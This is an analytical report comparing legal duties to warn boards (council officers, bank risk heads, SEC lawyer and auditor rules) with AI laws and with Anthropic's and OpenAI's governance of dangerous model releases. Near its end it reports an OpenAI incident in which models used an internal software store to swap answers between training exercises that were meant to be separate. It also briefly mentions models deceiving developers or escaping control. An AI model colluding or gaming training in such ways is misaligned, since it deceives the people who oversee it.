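Article 76 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 requires banks to have a risk management function that is independent of the people who trade and lend. The function must have enough authority and resources, identify and report all material risks, and take an active part in every important decision about risk.

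A bank's head of risk must be able to go directly to the directors who supervise management, bypassing the executives. Where necessary, the risk function can also warn those directors about developments that "affect or may affect" the bank. This threshold is very low, which suits uncertain evidence. If the bank's property loans start to look risky, the head of risk can warn the directors without showing that anyone broke the law, or even that the loans will fail.

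The article lets the head of risk take concerns to the directors and bars removing the head of risk without the directors' consent, but it does not say when a concern is serious enough that the head of risk must raise it. It sets no deadline or form for a warning. The directors decide how much information on risk they receive, in what format and how often. The article does not require the bank to pause the lending, the directors to respond, or anyone to send the warning to the bank's regulator.

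As a result, many warnings probably arrive in regular risk reports. This makes them easier to give, because nobody has to declare an emergency, but also easier to miss. A director reading a 200-page pack may not notice that one paragraph is the head of risk trying to stop something.

### Lawyers who must go up the ladder

After the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to set rules for companies' lawyers. The rules, in 17 CFR Part 205, took effect in 2003 and cover both in-house and outside lawyers who represent a company in matters before the SEC.

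The duty begins when a lawyer becomes aware of credible evidence that a serious breach of securities law or of a duty to the company is reasonably likely. The lawyer does not need proof. But the test is worded as a double negative. The evidence must make it "unreasonable" for a prudent lawyer "not to conclude" that a breach was likely. This gives a lawyer who wants to stay out of trouble some room to decide that the evidence falls short.

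Suppose a company lawyer finds emails suggesting that the sales team invented an order.

1. The lawyer reports the emails at once to the chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive.
2. The chief legal officer looks into the matter. If there was no breach, the chief legal officer tells the lawyer why. Otherwise the chief legal officer must take reasonable steps to get the company to respond properly, and tell the lawyer what they are.
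3. If the lawyer does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer reports to the board's audit committee, to another committee of independent directors, or to the whole board.
4. If the response is still inadequate, the lawyer explains why to the people who received the reports.

A lawyer who reasonably thinks the first step would be futile can go straight to the directors. A company can also set up a special committee of independent directors in advance to receive reports in place of the chief legal officer.

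The lawyer may report in person, by telephone or in writing. The rules set no fixed deadline for a response and do not stop the company from acting in the meantime, so the company can easily carry out a decision before the investigation into it ends.

A company's lawyer is allowed to tell the SEC in some cases, for example to prevent a breach likely to do investors substantial financial harm, but does not have to. In 2002 the SEC proposed that outside lawyers who got no adequate response should, in some cases, have to resign and notify it. Many lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them, and the SEC never adopted the proposal. Engineers may likewise stop mentioning doubtful results to a safety officer if each one could end up with a regulator.

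### Auditors and the one-day clock

Outside auditors of companies listed in the United States must follow a stricter rule, section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995. An auditor who comes across signs of an illegal act must determine whether it likely happened. If so, the auditor must tell management as soon as practicable and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.

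The auditor must then report formally to the whole board if three things are true: the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts; management and the board have not dealt with it properly in good time; and this failure is likely to make the auditor resign or depart from the standard audit report.

If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice by the end of Tuesday. If the auditor has no copy by then, it must send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday, even if it resigns. If the auditor gave the report orally, it must send the written record of it.

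The company gets the first chance to tell the regulator, and the auditor does so only if the company fails to. Directors who stay silent can therefore delay disclosure by one day at most. The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what the report says, which matters a great deal when the report accuses a client of breaking the law.

Fixed deadlines begin only with the formal report, though. Before that, an auditor can spend weeks deciding whether the effect is material or whether management's response is adequate, and an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to take that time. By the time of the report, the company has usually done whatever the auditor is worried about, whereas a lab's safety officer wants to warn the board before the release.

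### The six choices side by side

| Officer | What triggers the warning | Who receives it | Form | Does the decision pause? | Must anyone answer? | Does an outsider get a copy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council finance officer | Unlawful spending or conduct, or spending likely to exceed resources | Full council or its executive, with copies to all councillors | Written report | Yes, until the end of the first business day after the meeting | Yes, at a meeting within 21 days | Yes, the auditor |
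| Council monitoring officer | A breach of the law, actual or likely | Full council or its executive, with copies to all councillors | Written report | Yes, until the end of the first business day after the meeting | Yes, at a meeting within 21 days | Not automatically |
| Ship operator's designated person | Concerns about the safety of a ship or about pollution | Highest level of management | None set | No, though the captain can refuse to sail | No, though the company must investigate reported hazards | No, but inspectors check the safety system |
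| Bank's head of risk | Developments that affect or may affect the bank | Directors who supervise management | None set | No | No | No |
| Listed company's lawyer | Credible evidence that a serious breach is reasonably likely | Chief legal officer, then independent directors or the board | Spoken or written | No | Yes, within a reasonable time | No, though the lawyer may tell the SEC in some cases |
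| Listed company's auditor | A likely illegal act; for the formal report, a material one that the company has not put right | Management and the audit committee, then the whole board | Spoken or written, with a record | No | The company must notify the SEC within one business day | Yes, the SEC |

**Trigger.** A breach of the law is the easiest trigger to defend, because the officer can point to a statute. But it is too narrow for an AI lab, where a dangerous release may be legal. The bank's trigger covers almost any danger, but the officer must decide when to speak, which is hard under pressure from an impatient chief executive. A lab could combine the two by naming some events that always require a warning, such as a test result over a set limit or an unfinished required test, and leaving the officer free to warn about anything else. In the Friday example, the unfinished second test would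 require a warning.

**Recipient.** Sending a warning to every councillor makes it very difficult to suppress, but it requires a large meeting and the warning is likely to leak. Sending it up through levels of management gives managers a chance to fix the problem quietly, but each level takes time and may include the person who caused the problem. A lab that is days from a launch probably has time for only one level. A small board committee that can meet by telephone seems the best choice, provided that the chief executive does not control which warnings reach it.

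**Form.** A written warning is harder to deny later, but it takes longer to prepare, and lawyers may want to edit it because a court might read it. A telephone call takes five minutes, but the listener can remember it differently from the caller. The auditor's rule accepts a spoken warning as long as a record exists, which is a sensible compromise.

If a warning to the board automatically pauses a launch, the safety officer will wait for better evidence before giving one. Suppose the officer thinks there is a one in five chance that the network test has found a real danger, which is reason enough to tell the board. If telling the board delays the launch by three weeks, the officer may first spend several days looking for evidence that raises the chance to four in five, while the directors know nothing about it. An officer who warns and turns out to be wrong will also find it harder to warn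 again.

Having no pause is worse when the decision is irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights. The officer's warning should probably trigger a pause only for steps that the lab could not reverse before the directors answer. The pause should cover only the disputed release, so that a concern about one model does not halt the company's other work. The 2003 change to the councils' rules is also worth copying, because the lab must still be able to fix the model or restrict access to it during the pause.

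The councils' pause also has the advantage of ending once the councillors have considered the report, even if they reject it, so the officer can force a discussion but cannot impose a result. Twenty-one days is far too long for a lab that releases models every few weeks. A pause of two or three days would be easier to accept, and an officer would be less afraid to use a power that delays colleagues so briefly.

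Requiring the directors to answer each warning takes up their time, and if warnings are frequent they may start signing standard replies. Without the requirement, a busy board can reject a warning by never considering it. "A reasonable time" is too vague for a release decision, because the chief executive may consider a reasonable time to be one that ends after the launch. The rule needs a deadline in hours or days, and the pause should last until the answer arrives, as it does in the councils.

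Sending a copy of a warning to someone outside the company makes the warning much harder to ignore, but also much more serious to send. The copy may also expose trade secrets or describe a weakness that criminals could exploit. The auditors' rule limits these drawbacks by requiring the formal report to go outside only after the company has failed to act. Its conditions are too demanding for a lab, however, because the safety officer would have to reach firm conclusions about disputed science. A missed deadline is a simpler condition, because anyone can check whether the board has replied. Since a board could meet the deadline with a bad reply, a lab might also send out a copy whenever the directors overrule the officer on a release that they cannot take back.

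## What the law requires of AI developers and their officers

None of the main AI laws in the United States or Europe requires a named person in a lab to warn the board about a dangerous model. The duties and fines in these laws fall on the company. Officers of Delaware companies do have a personal duty to report serious warning signs upward, but it comes from court decisions rather than a statute, and stockholders rarely win suits to enforce it.

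| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Directors see employees' safety disclosures every quarter |
| EU code of practice | In use, but companies choose whether to sign | A board committee for risk, and a risk executive who does not run research or products |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The company publishes how it governs safety |
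| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same quarterly disclosures, plus an outside audit |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | A board committee and an outside auditor |
| Lord Holmes's bill (UK) | Not law | A compulsory AI officer |

### California's quarterly disclosures

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These companies have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million the year before. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the law's text as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The framework covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than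 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's "internal governance practices" for ensuring that it carries out the rest. The law lets the company decide what those practices are, so a lab can comply without a safety officer or a board committee.

Whatever the company does write in its framework becomes binding. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff published by METR. Suppose the lab in the Friday example had promised in its published framework that its safety officer would tell the board about any unfinished test before a release. If the officer kept quiet and the lab released the model, the lab would have broken California law. The state's attorney general could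 sue the lab, but the officer would face no penalty under SB 53.

This gives labs a reason to keep their promises vague. A lab can also withdraw a promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group, so bad publicity probably matters more.

SB 53 also gives some employees a route to the board. A large developer must have a channel for anonymous reports from employees who assess or manage the risk of the most serious incidents. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the law. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused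 of wrongdoing in a report.

This is the closest California comes to a duty to inform the board, and it makes it much harder for executives to hide a complaint permanently. But it is too slow for a release decision. If a tester reported the bad network result on Wednesday, the company could lawfully wait almost three months before showing the report to the directors. The directors do not have to reply, and employees do not have to use the channel. The rule covers only disclosures made through this channel, so it presumably excludes a safety officer's ordinary memo to the chief executive.

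The state can learn of a safety incident before the board does. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened, but the term also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

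Large developers also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. California therefore has an outside reader, as the British system does, but the summary is the company's own and may leave out the safety officer's objection.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. CIO Dive reported at the time that the law would require developers to make a senior employee responsible for compliance. The amendment repealed and replaced that version, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the change to March 2026. Much of the new text came from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations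 (RAISE Act)*.

The agreed amendments to New York's law require developers to publish details of their internal governance, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains, and to report incidents within 72 hours. But the law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it does less than California's to bring bad news to directors. Regulators may be able to ask for more detail under the rulemaking section of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

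A senior employee responsible for compliance would not necessarily have a duty to warn the board. That person could meet the legal requirement by reporting every doubt only to the chief executive, who might be the one pushing to release the model.

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The act repeats the rules on internal governance and quarterly disclosures in California's SB 53 almost word for word. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine mistakenly lists the quarterly disclosures among the ways Illinois goes beyond California.

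Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor to check whether it is complying with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with any permitted redactions and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

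DLA Piper (2026) describes the Illinois act as the only AI law in the country that requires an outside audit. An auditor could tell the public that a lab's safety officer cannot reach a director without the chief executive's permission. But the act does not define how much power the officer must have, and an auditor who wants to be hired again may judge this leniently. An annual audit also comes too late for any particular release. A company that breaks the law faces fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the officer faces no fine.

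All three state laws are vulnerable to federal action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and CIO Dive reported in December 2025 that President Trump had ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers created by the models' advanced abilities. The code of practice describes one way to comply, but companies may use other methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The *Overview* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

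The code's safety chapter, published online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is much more specific than the American laws about who does what. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs. The code presumes that a larger company has divided them properly if it makes these appointments:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
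- The executives who run research and products own the risks that their work creates. They may pass parts of this job to the managers below them.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and carries out risk assessments. This executive must not also run research or product development.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the whole system is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

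These jobs closely resemble the IIA's three lines, with the board above them. A safety officer would normally have the third job. The ban on also running research or products is valuable because it stops the person whose team built the model from checking the network test.

But the code expressly requires only the assurance provider to report to the board. It does not give the chief risk officer a right to meet directors alone, which European banks must give their heads of risk. A lab could make all four appointments and still have its chief risk officer report only to the chief executive.

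Signatories also promise to give their risk staff enough money, people, computing power and information, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk and giving them enough independence to assess risk without bias. These are only indicators, so a company could argue that its culture is healthy without meeting all of them.

The code's rules on releases may help a safety officer more. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it set beforehand, with a safety margin for uncertainty. It must explain that finding, and how it decided to proceed, in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the Friday example, the lab would have to explain to the AI Office why it was safe to release the model before finishing the second test. The chief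 executive may find it easier to wait a week than to write that explanation. But the code does not specifically require the report to include the safety officer's objection, and the AI Office may let the company send the full version up to 15 business days late.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

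A safety officer can send a warning to a board committee, but the companies can change or abandon this arrangement without legally breaching the accord. A company that lies about the arrangement may still violate state law. SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which would probably cover a false claim to have an independent auditor.

### What Delaware directors must watch for

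Company law gives directors a more personal reason to want warnings. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* that directors did not have to look for wrongdoing unless they had cause for suspicion. The Court of Chancery moved away from this rule in *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them important information.

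The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed directors' oversight duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its reports. Liability requires bad faith in either case.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed stockholders of Blue Bell to proceed with a claim that its directors had no system for monitoring food safety. A 2015 listeria outbreak linked to the company's ice cream had killed three people. The stockholders alleged that managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to tell directors about such findings. Blue Bell answered that it followed food safety regulations and that government inspectors visited its plants. The court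 decided that neither fact showed that the directors themselves had tried to monitor the company's most important safety risk.

Stockholders made similar allegations about Boeing after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They said that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that managers told the board about safety only when they chose to. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed the main claims against the directors to proceed. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson to whom some of its employees could take concerns.

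An AI lab's board could be in much the same position as Blue Bell's. If the lab sells little besides access to its models, a court might well treat dangerous models as the equivalent of contaminated ice cream. Directors who adopt a written rule that the safety officer must tell the board about bad test results are partly protecting themselves, because the stockholders in both cases said this kind of rule was missing.

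### Why these claims usually fail

The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Stockholders must satisfy the rule about asking the board first, which ended the claim against Fairhurst, and must also describe specific facts suggesting bad faith before they can question any witnesses. To find those facts, they usually ask for the company's records. Since Delaware changed its law in 2025, these have mostly been minutes and papers prepared for the board, and emails have been much harder to get. Stockholders should therefore be able to see a formal warning to the directors, but probably not a worried message to a colleague.

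Directors can also be careless without being liable. Hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and used its product to reach its customers. Stockholders sued, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack became public. The Court of Chancery dismissed their case in 2022. It accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company but found no bad faith, and the directors had not allowed the company to break the law. Delaware judges have been very reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to control a business risk that was legal to take.

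A weak response to a warning can also be enough for directors to avoid liability. McDonald's directors escaped liability for the company's sexual harassment problems because they had hired consultants, revised policies and introduced new training. The court did not require those measures to succeed.

The AI laws may make it easier to sue over a dangerous release. Before SB 53, a lab that released a model in breach of its own framework was mostly just breaking a promise. Doing so now violates state law, so directors who knowingly allow it cannot as easily defend it as a business risk. The quarterly disclosures also make it harder for directors to claim that they were not informed.

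### The officer's own duty

In the 2023 McDonald's ruling, the court based officers' duty to report warning signs partly on the law of agency, which requires people who act for others to pass on information those others need.

A safety officer's duty to warn the board is clearest when the company is about to break the law. Suppose the lab's published framework requires the second network test before release. An officer who knows the team has not finished the test and deliberately says nothing may be acting in bad faith. If the framework does not mention the test, the duty is much less certain, so a lab that keeps its framework vague weakens its officer's legal duty to speak.

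The ruling does not require officers to take every warning to the board. Depending on the officer's position, telling the chief executive may be enough. It is also unclear whether every head of safety is legally an officer. One whom the board has never appointed may be an ordinary employee, who owes the company narrower duties.

The board normally decides whether the company sues an officer for staying silent, and directors who wanted a release are unlikely to sue someone for failing to object to it. The duty is probably more useful to an officer who is inclined to speak, because the officer can tell an irritated chief executive that staying quiet might break the law.

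### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Under section 365 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. A safety officer can therefore tell the board about a danger to hospital patients without showing that it would hurt profits.

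The patients still cannot sue, because under the same section directors owe them no duty, and only stockholders with a large enough stake can claim that the board failed to balance these interests. In a private company, those stockholders must together own at least 2% of the shares. Directors also meet the balancing requirement if they have no conflict of interest, inform themselves, and reach a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Public benefit status makes it safer for a board to delay a release but rarely forces it to.

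### Proposals for a compulsory AI officer

Recent American proposals rely more on auditors than on officers. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has passed a law requiring state officials to study a similar system.

In Britain, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed making the officer compulsory. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill passed the House of Lords in May 2024 but lapsed when Parliament closed for the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, without the government's support, and it has not become law.

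The bill would require ministers to make regulations under which every business that develops, deploys or uses AI must have a designated AI officer. The officer would have to ensure that the business uses AI safely, ethically and without bias or discrimination, and to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the data it uses is unbiased. Companies that publish a detailed strategic report, mostly large listed ones, would name the officer in it and describe what the officer had done.

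This would put a duty on a named person, but it is the wrong duty for the Friday example. An officer who must "ensure" safety would seem to be to blame if the model caused harm, yet would have no stated power to stop a release or right to see the board, and so no clear way to make the directors share the decision. The bill is also so broad that a hairdresser who uses a chatbot to take bookings would need an officer.

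A narrower bill could cover only the largest developers, list the events that require a warning, and name the board as the recipient. Section 114 of the *Local Government Finance Act 1988* already sets equivalent rules for the finance officers of English councils.

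## Who holds the role in AI labs, and how their reports reach the board

The main AI laws do not require a lab to appoint an officer who must warn the board, so each lab sets its own rules for who hears about a dangerous model and when. Anthropic has a named officer who approves releases with the chief executive. Its board usually receives the documents after the two have decided. OpenAI has a board committee that can stop a release, but the staff who assess the danger advise the executives first.

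### Anthropic's officer helps make the decision

In the first version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024.

A chief science officer presumably runs research, so Anthropic would need someone else as the separate risk executive that the EU code of practice describes.

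Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists the officer's current duties. The officer puts the policy into practice, interprets it, proposes changes to it, makes sure it has enough resources and checks major contracts against it. The officer also receives reports that someone has broken the policy, and approves decisions to develop or release models. The list, which is not exhaustive, does not include warning the board.

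The policy's main document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It sets out how dangerous the company's models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. It reaches the board like this:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft, and outside experts usually do too.
3. The chief executive and the officer read the report and the comments. They make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any plans to develop or release models that depend on it.
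4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the employees' comments to the board. They send the same papers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management that elects some of the directors.

The best part of this procedure is that the directors get the employees' comments as well as the conclusion. If a tester wrote on the draft that the network test had gone badly, the directors could read that in the tester's own words, but only after the decision.

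In the Friday example, the directors might not read it for months. Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for each release, and a report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If a newly released model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, the company must publish a separate analysis of the model's risks, but the policy does not require anyone to send that analysis to the directors first.

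The officer would still have to approve the release, so they could presumably hold it up by refusing. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and it does not refer the dispute to the board, which would be the obvious solution.

In one case, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This applies when Anthropic concludes that its model is dangerous but decides to go ahead, and a major reason is that competitors already sell models nearly as dangerous, so one more adds little risk. Requiring a second opinion here is sensible, because a company in a race can nearly always find a competitor to point to. The requirement is weaker, however, because the chief executive and the officer presumably judge how large a role this argument played.

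The officer also has fewer fixed rules to rely on than in 2023. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Since version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to do the second by itself. It still promises to delay in some situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But the officer can less often point to a promise to stop, and must more often persuade the chief executive that the risk outweighs the benefit.

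California probably cannot fine Anthropic for breaking this policy, because the company calls it voluntary and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. A promise about the officer would become enforceable under SB 53 only if Anthropic repeated it in those documents, although the law's ban on materially false statements could still apply.

### Reports from Anthropic's employees

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken its policy can report this by name or anonymously. Anthropic revised the procedure in February 2026 and published it that March. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the revision added more channels and a way to ask informally about a possible violation. An informal question does not count as a report, so it does not start the procedure that leads to the board.

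At Anthropic, a report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer by default, but employees can choose another recipient. The options include at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and keep a record. It also promises to protect the employee from retaliation.

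The board gets a quarterly update on all of these reports, including those the company rejected. The company must also notify the board promptly if it confirms a report and finds that the report involves a material safety risk.

The person who investigates a report controls how quickly it reaches the board, and by default that person is the officer who approves releases. Suppose a tester reports on Wednesday that colleagues skipped a step that the policy requires before Friday's release. If the investigator confirms this on Thursday and considers the risk material, the directors should hear before the release. If the investigation takes two weeks, they hear after the release. If the investigator rejects the report, the directors learn of it in the next quarterly update, perhaps three months later. A careful tester would therefore address the report to someone else, or make it about the officer's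 approval of the release so that it reaches a director.

The procedure has no equivalent rule for a report about the chief executive. The tester could send it to the officer or to the other executive, but both presumably work for the chief executive.

The procedure also covers only breaches of the policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, stresses in its analysis of an earlier version that the procedure is not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. A dangerous release may break no rule, especially now that the policy no longer lists the tests a model must pass. In the Friday example, the tester might struggle to say which rule the unfinished second test had broken.

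Other channels fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* include an emergency alert for harmful uses of its products and a forum where staff can raise general concerns, but the promises about telling the board apply only to reports of noncompliance. SB 53 requires a broader anonymous channel, which employees who assess catastrophic risk can use even if nobody has broken a rule.

### Anthropic's directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

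On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic became a publicly traded company, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who gets to say no there when profit and safety conflict. A small part of the answer is that Anthropic's lawyers and auditors must now report serious breaches upward, under rules that apply to listed companies. For most other dangers, the answer depends on who sits on the board.

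Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares, names Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as a director. Daniela Amodei, his sister and the company's president, chairs the board. A safety officer who wrote to the chair about a release the chief executive wanted would be writing to another executive.

The officer would do better to write to a director from outside management. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as lead independent director. It also describes a board safety and risk committee, whose members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A committee of two can meet by telephone at short notice, even if one member runs a large company. But the *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not mention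 this committee. It promises papers to "the Board" without specifying who opens them.

The Trust can put pressure on the directors because it holds a special class of share that lets it elect and remove a majority of them. The trustees themselves own no shares in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) emphasised when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them in July. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

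Version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, gave the Trust a larger role in checking risk. Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly on matters such as training, test results and safeguards. The trustees can also require a public or private external review of a Risk Report, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewers.

The reviewers are the closest Anthropic has to outside readers. The policy excludes anyone who has a financial interest in the company or whose income depends entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. Reviewers receive an almost complete copy of the report within a week of the directors and have 30 days to comment publicly. They are not entitled to the employees' comments that the directors and trustees receive. A review is compulsory only if the trustees request one, or if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the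 public version leaves out something important. The officer alone can declare that the public version does so, which gives the officer a small power to bring in outsiders.

The Trust's power in a serious dispute is less clear. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to work through the directors. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, apparently a repost of another outlet's story, the Trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. If this account is right, the Trust needs the founders' agreement to choose a majority of the board.

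Together, the seven founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

The trustees could not replace directors nearly fast enough to stop a release on Friday. The threat of removal might still make directors take a warning seriously, but only if the trustees know that the directors received it. The trustees see the Risk Reports and the employees' comments on them, but under the policy they do not receive the quarterly updates on noncompliance, so they may never learn which reports a director ignored.

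### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI relies more on groups than on a single officer. Under the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff reviewed the evidence about a model and recommended what to do. The chief executive or a delegate made the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee could look into that decision and ask management for information, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI may have changed these steps since.

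In the Friday example, the advisory group could recommend waiting a week, and the chief executive could reject the advice. The framework did not make any one member responsible for telling the directors. OpenAI also has a head of preparedness, a post that has changed hands more than once since 2023, but the framework did not give that person a duty to warn the board either. The committee had the right to ask, but its members could use that right only if they knew there was something to ask about.

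OpenAI's safety committee is unusually powerful. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the for-profit company, and it can order the company to halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair may attend the for-profit board's meetings and see its safety information. On safety questions, the for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the stockholders' financial interests. These terms were among the conditions on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure the for-profit company in October 2025.

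Under these conditions, a safety officer would not need to prove that a release broke a rule, because the committee can stop a release even if it follows every rule. A director also could not reply that waiting a week would cost too much money.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, and the boards of both the for-profit company and the nonprofit, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's centre for AI standards. If the safety officer and the chief scientist disagreed about the network test, Christiano could probably judge the results himself instead of guessing whom to believe.

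Formal powers can be hard to use, though. As Stokel-Walker recalls, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Halting one release is a much smaller step, but the members of a committee considering it will remember what happened to their predecessors.

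OpenAI has also given its staff a new way to report incidents in which a model misbehaves, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it and decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI will publicly disclose cases that need no investigation within six business days, and those that need a little within twelve. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, will take longer. If the reviewers decide against disclosing an incident, an employee who disagrees can take the matter to senior leadership.

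The deadlines are the best feature of this procedure. OpenAI announced the procedure on 16 September 2026 and disclosed six incidents at the same time, the earliest from October 2025. In one, models had used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers between training exercises that were supposed to be separate.

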